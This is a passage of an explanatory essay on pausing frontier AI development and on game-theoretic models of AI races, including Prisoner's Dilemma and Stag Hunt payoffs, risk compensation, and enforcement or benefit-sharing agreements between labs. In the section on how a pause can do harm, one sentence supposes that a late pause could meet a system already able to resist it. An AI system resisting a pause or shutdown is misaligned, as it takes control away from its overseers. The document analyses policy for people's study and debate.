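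Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic has delayed a model, withheld others from general release and moved staff, which a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do on this scale. But its waiting period is less than a quarter as long as the shortest its chief executive recommends, and Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they evidently didn't expect the delay to be very costly.

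The critics are right that the laboratories are still racing, though some are now moving more slowly than they could. Amodei doesn't really deny this. He says that pacing does not mean halting, and that being the leading company makes it easier to draw others into a "race to the top" on safety, even though it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that this is a bad tradeoff if the safety standards at the top are still far too low. Whether they are too low depends on how hard alignment is, which a company's good conduct cannot settle.

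The institute overstates its case when it says experts agree that pursuing self-improvement will rapidly create systems people can't control. Many experts think careful steps could keep such systems under control. The institute demands that Anthropic stop pursuing self-improvement and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. Amodei now supports binding laws, so he and the institute still disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should stop before those laws exist.

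In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He concludes that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. He is less interested in whether Amodei is sincere, and his objection would stand even if every executive were honest. In the imagined training run, someone who doesn't have to explain the lost revenue should decide whether to stop in the fifth week.

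### How a pause can do harm

Other critics fear that slowing down will make things worse. Favaro and Clark think more time would probably be good, but warn that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. They say a pause by one laboratory mostly changes which laboratory leads. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but only a weak one against a short pause. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart, so a company that delays by six weeks may lose its lead but will still be able to compete.

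A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in capability. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years while factories keep producing chips, and the available computing power doubles each year. When the ban ends, developers can start with runs four times as large as before. They take one big step instead of two moderate ones with a chance to test the model after each. The resulting model will be further from anything they have studied, so they will be worse at estimating what they can safely handle.

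Rules that cover only part of the work may push developers towards the rest. If a law limits the size of training runs, researchers will put more effort into improving algorithms or getting more out of finished models, which inspectors will find harder to detect than large training runs. A pause in releases protects the public from misuse, but a laboratory that keeps using its unreleased models for research can get further ahead while outsiders know less about those models. Anthropic says it has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, which reduces this problem as long as the delay lasts.

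A pause can also come at the wrong time. In Bostrom's timing model, much of the safety progress comes after a system capable of superintelligence exists, so each month of a pause before then would do less good. If that pause seemed pointless, people might be unwilling to pause again. If a pause comes too late, the system may already be able to resist it.

If nobody has agreed on what ends a pause, it may collapse when a government loses patience, or continue for decades after the danger has passed. On Bostrom's person-affecting standard, continuing that long would lead to a great many deaths. Enforcing a pause could also be dangerous, because an authority that controlled every advanced chip would have enormous power over everyone who depends on AI.

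Most of these are arguments against a badly designed pause. Lockstep avoids several of them in principle, because it lets capability rise a little whenever developers show that their safeguards have kept up. Developers would have no fixed end date to wait for and less reason to stockpile chips. But regulators would need a trustworthy way to judge the safeguards, and even METR and Anthropic currently disagree about whether the same models should have set off an early warning.

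## How competition changes the answer

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to ask why rivals who would all prefer to slow down might not do so.

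A developer can believe that alignment should come first and still go ahead with self-improvement, because it controls only its own decision. If others will start anyway, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits and still faces much of the danger. The strength of this excuse depends mainly on how much danger one more project adds.

### When each project adds its own risk

Conitzer treats the decision as a game between two developers, each of which either starts self-improvement or abstains. A developer that starts gains a benefit of 1, and each project started causes expected damage of *r* to both developers. Since *r* combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, it can be greater than 1.

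Suppose the risks add up, so each developer suffers damage of 2*r* if both start. Whatever the other developer does, starting brings you a benefit of 1 and adds *r* to the damage you suffer, so you start if *r* is below 1. You ignore the damage you do to the other developer, who reasons in the same way. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than if neither had started when *r* is above 1/2. The table shows the results when *r* is 3/4, with yours first.

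| | Other starts | Other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **You abstain** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, although both would be better off if neither confessed. The game has this form when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is below 1/2, both developers start and both gain. If it is above 1, starting also hurts the developer that starts, so both abstain without needing an agreement.

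### When one project carries the whole risk

The risks might not add up. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger, because if one project is going to destroy the world, a second can't make things any worse. Here are the results when *r* is 3/2:

| | Other starts | Other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
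| **You abstain** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If the other developer abstains, you do better to abstain too. If the other starts, you may as well start, because you face the same danger either way and will at least get the benefit. So when *r* is above 1, there are two stable outcomes: both start, or neither does. This is a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, and each will settle for a rabbit if they doubt that the other will turn up.

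Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad outcome, since abstaining seems natural, and offers another story. You and a neighbour rent the two halves of a house that may be made of extremely flammable material. You both like candles. If it is flammable, a single candle will burn down the whole house, so if your neighbour lights candles, you lose nothing by lighting your own. Conitzer's best explanation for why either of you would start is habit. You both used to light tiny candles that gave off too little heat to start a fire, and one day the shops had only large ones. Each of you still expected the other to light candles, so you both did.

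AI developers may have formed a similar habit by competing over systems that were too weak to do much harm. That would make the bad outcome easier to escape than the one in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither developer wants to start if the other doesn't, so they would only have to change what they expect of each other.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two games. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, both developers gain from starting when *r* is below 2/3, and they face a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1. There are two stable outcomes when *r* is between 1 and 2, and both developers abstain when it is above 2.

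*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result in terms of the probability of doom. It assumes that only the winner's AI matters, so a second project adds no risk, and that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If winning has value *W* and doom has value −*D*, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the probability of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*) and a Stag Hunt when it is above. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

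The essay therefore argues that two governments, or two companies, could reach an agreement even if both thought doom fairly unlikely. This depends on how much their leaders want to win. One commenter pointed out that for an ageing leader, superintelligence might mean living more or less for ever instead of dying. If that leader considered winning as good as doom is bad, the race would remain a Prisoner's Dilemma until the probability of doom reached 50%.

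### When safer AI leaves everyone worse off

In Conitzer's first game, when risks add up, alignment research that makes self-improvement somewhat safer can lead both developers to start before it is safe enough for them to benefit. Conitzer does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the payoffs.

| Damage from each project (*r*) | What both developers do | Result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Abstain | 0 |
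| 0.95 | Start | −0.9 |
| 0.75 | Start | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | Start | 0 |
| 0.25 | Start | 0.5 |

If researchers reduce *r* from 1.1 to 0.75, each project does about a third less damage, but there are now two projects instead of none. To leave the developers better off than before, the researchers would have to cut the damage by more than half, or the developers would have to agree to wait until the researchers had done so. More capable AI can also leave both developers worse off, even if safety doesn't change. If the damage stays at 1.1 but the benefit rises from 1 to 1.2, both developers start and each ends up with a net payoff of −1.

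The trap disappears if a single project creates the whole risk. When *r* falls from 1.1 to 0.9 in that game, both developers start and each gains 0.1. The trap also disappears if both developers have already started, because safety research then reduces the damage from existing projects. The leading laboratories already use AI for part of the work of improving AI, so the trap mainly applies to steps they haven't yet taken, such as letting AI build its successor without human help.

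Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the added safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when rival states are holding back their riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer can reduce the total risk less than expected, or even increase it.

The same effect can arise under the simple rule for when to launch superintelligence, *m*/(*m* + *r*). If the risk from a launch falls by 10% a year (*r*), humanity should wait under this rule until the risk is down to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war (*m*) would launch once the risk fell to about 9%. If researchers publish a method that cuts the risk from 15% to 5%, that government will launch at once, though humanity would do better to wait.

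But the government would otherwise have waited about five years and then launched at 9% risk, which is worse than 5%. The method raises the total risk only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped that later launch or made it much safer. That possibility is a reason to seek agreements along with better methods, but it doesn't do much to justify keeping the methods secret.

If developers are already racing, risk compensation may cancel only part of the benefit of better safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and no laboratory changes its speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research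 from 50% to 61%, which raises the chance to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the gain.

### A race in which precautions cost time

Developers also choose how carefully to proceed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this choice in a race with the following rules:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
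3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions cost it speed.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If it cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*μ*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

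*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike one another more, and when differences in capability matter less. The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to calculate the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
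|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

An enmity of 1 is extreme because it means a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. But with five teams, the risk is substantial even at an enmity of 0.5.

In this table, the danger rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak has to skimp on safety to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. When capability matters little and enmity is low, however, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

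This apparent argument for secrecy depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also plays a part. The chance of winning depends on the lead and on how "decisive" the race is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and over 99% if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

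When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut their precautions if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making everyone's capability public is safer than letting each state know only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Overestimating a rival can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

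These results concern information about who is ahead. Sharing the research itself, by contrast, can remove the lead. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish everything they learn about capability slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group, because none of them can get ahead. Gan notes that in practice publication comes late, leaves out private research and also reaches foreign rivals.

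A developer may also behave differently when it is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race and found that they responded to their opponent's last move. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. People in a laboratory game risk much less than a company does, so this is weak evidence about how executives would act. Still, it suggests a policy meant to preserve the leader's advantage could make the other developers more reckless.

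### More developers, and developers who disagree

Adding developers makes Conitzer's dilemma worse. If *n* developers start and their risks add up, each gets 1 − *nr*, so the dilemma begins at *r* = 1/*n* instead of 1/2. When *r* is 0.4, two developers would each gain 0.2. Three would each lose 0.2, but all of them would still start.

Gan also finds that laboratories race harder as their number grows, even when adding laboratories doesn't itself make AI more dangerous. In Gan's model, two laboratories devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three devote 50% and face a 75% chance, and four devote 95% and face an 81% chance. As laboratories are added, each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn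 (2026) find that once the number of firms passes a threshold, all of them race, even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly everything) to leave them worse off.

Gan's model also shows how much faster rivals go than they would like to go together. Under a common rule, the three laboratories would accept another month's delay if it reduced the accumulated risk by 0.25 percentage points, the monthly cost of waiting. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the figure triples to 0.75. A month's delay also gives each of its two rivals a better chance at the prize, which adds 3.75 points per rival. The total is

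3 × 0.25 + 2 × 3.75 = 8.25 points

so a racing laboratory refuses many delays that all three would welcome as a common rule. The race takes 18 months, compared with 69 under the rule, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition to fit them.

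Real developers disagree about *r*, unlike Conitzer's players. Suppose the risks add up, and one developer thinks *r* is 0.3 while the other thinks it is 1.2. The optimist starts and the pessimist abstains, though the pessimist expects to lose 1.2 as a result. If one project is enough to create the whole risk, the pessimist starts too, because the danger is already there. In both games, the more optimistic developer determines how much danger everyone faces.

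When there are many developers, at least one is likely to be too optimistic. If *r* is really 1.2 and each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of judging it to be below 1, there is a 65% chance that at least one will start. This gives a developer reason to distrust its own optimism when others with similar evidence are holding back.

### Going partway

Conitzer admits that the choice between starting and abstaining is a simplification, and suggests that people could make the decision more clear-cut by agreeing on a red line. Without one, developers can automate a little more of their research each month.

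Suppose that two developers each choose what share of their research to automate. Each gets a benefit equal to its own share and suffers damage equal to half the square of the two shares added together, so doubling both shares doubles the benefit but quadruples the damage. If each automates a quarter, each gets a benefit of 1/4 and suffers damage of 1/8. The net gain of 1/8 is the most they can both get, but each could gain more by automating further while the other stays at a quarter. If they behave alike, they stop only when each has automated half. The benefit and the damage are then both 1/2, so competition has eliminated the entire net gain even though neither developer has automated all its research.

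Partial steps also give developers a chance to respond to one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *r* at 3/4, each could promise to abstain as long as the other does, and to start in every later round once the other starts. Breaking the promise brings a gain of 1/4 once and a loss of 1/2 in every later round, so neither developer gains overall by breaking it if the next round matters at least a third as much as this one. But this works only if the other developer can retaliate, which is impossible after a start that gives one developer permanent control or kills everyone.

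Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, where the firms' top speed is 1, and they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits whenever capability is ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, while its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is, compares with two cutoffs:

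- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping to a safe pace is stable and constant racing isn't.

If *g* is 1/2, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, firms may race even though both would earn more if both slowed down, because a firm that slowed down alone would only give up a lead.

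In the model, only some kinds of safety progress encourage restraint. If researchers make racing less dangerous, firms have less reason to hold back, as in Conitzer's game. If researchers make safety advance faster, both cutoffs fall, because firms that keep to the safe pace can grow almost as fast as firms that race. A faster way of making safety cases might therefore strengthen an agreement not to race, while a better way of surviving accidents might weaken it.

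Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten this delay.

### Enforcement and assurance

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise isn't enough, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other is certain to keep it. Somebody has to change the payoffs. With *r* at 3/4, a developer gains 1/4 by starting, so an expected penalty of more than 1/4 would deter it. If inspectors had only a 20% chance of catching a secret start, the penalty would have to exceed 1.25, which is more than the whole benefit. The inspectors would also have to catch the start while somebody could still impose the penalty.

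Sharing the benefits can work without punishment. Suppose a developer must give half of its gain to its rival. If it starts, it keeps only 1/2 and still loses *r*, so it starts only if *r* is below 1/2, which is when both gain from starting. An equal split therefore removes the dilemma when the risks add together. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong and colleagues' race model to firms that might promise in advance to share extraordinary profits.

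If each project also gives the rival a benefit of 0.6 without taking anything from the developer, both developers still start when *r* is 3/4, but each now gains 0.1 instead of losing 1/2. If each project harms the rival in some further way, for example by giving the winner power over the loser, the dilemma begins at a lower *r*.

Gan's figures also suggest that reducing the prize for speed would lower the risk of catastrophe more than making laboratories take account of the danger they cause. If speed made no difference to who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If each laboratory instead took full account of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall only to 33%. Gan built strong competition into the model to match the assumed speed of the race, so this ranking is less certain than the numbers suggest.

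Rivals can also trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the developer that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact because breaking it would leave that side worse off. This could suit a developer that would otherwise take risks to catch up, but the leader needs discoveries to share that don't help with the forbidden technology.

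In a Stag Hunt, developers need only enough confidence in one another to abstain. When one project carries the whole risk, abstaining is the better choice for a developer who thinks the chance that the other will also abstain is greater than 1/*r*. This threshold rises from 33% when *r* is 3 to 67% when *r* is 3/2 and 91% when *r* is 1.1. Safety research that reduces the danger without removing it can therefore make a fragile agreement harder to keep in this game too.

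Inspections can provide some of this confidence, but faster inspections don't always help. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop permanently but learn only later whether a rival has stopped, and that fear the rival may be a reckless type that never stops. If this news arrives too slowly, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. With a moderate level of trust, they can agree to stop at the same time. But if news then arrives somewhat faster, each firm may prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. If news arrives faster still, a firm can safely stop first because a sensible rival will soon follow.

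Developers may also disagree about which game they are in. If one believes that *r* is 3/2 and that a single project carries the whole risk, it will stop once it is sure the other will stop too. If the other thinks *r* is only 3/4, it will start as soon as nobody can punish it, and assurances from the first developer won't change its mind. An agreement between them needs either enforcement or evidence that persuades the second developer that the danger is greater than it thought.
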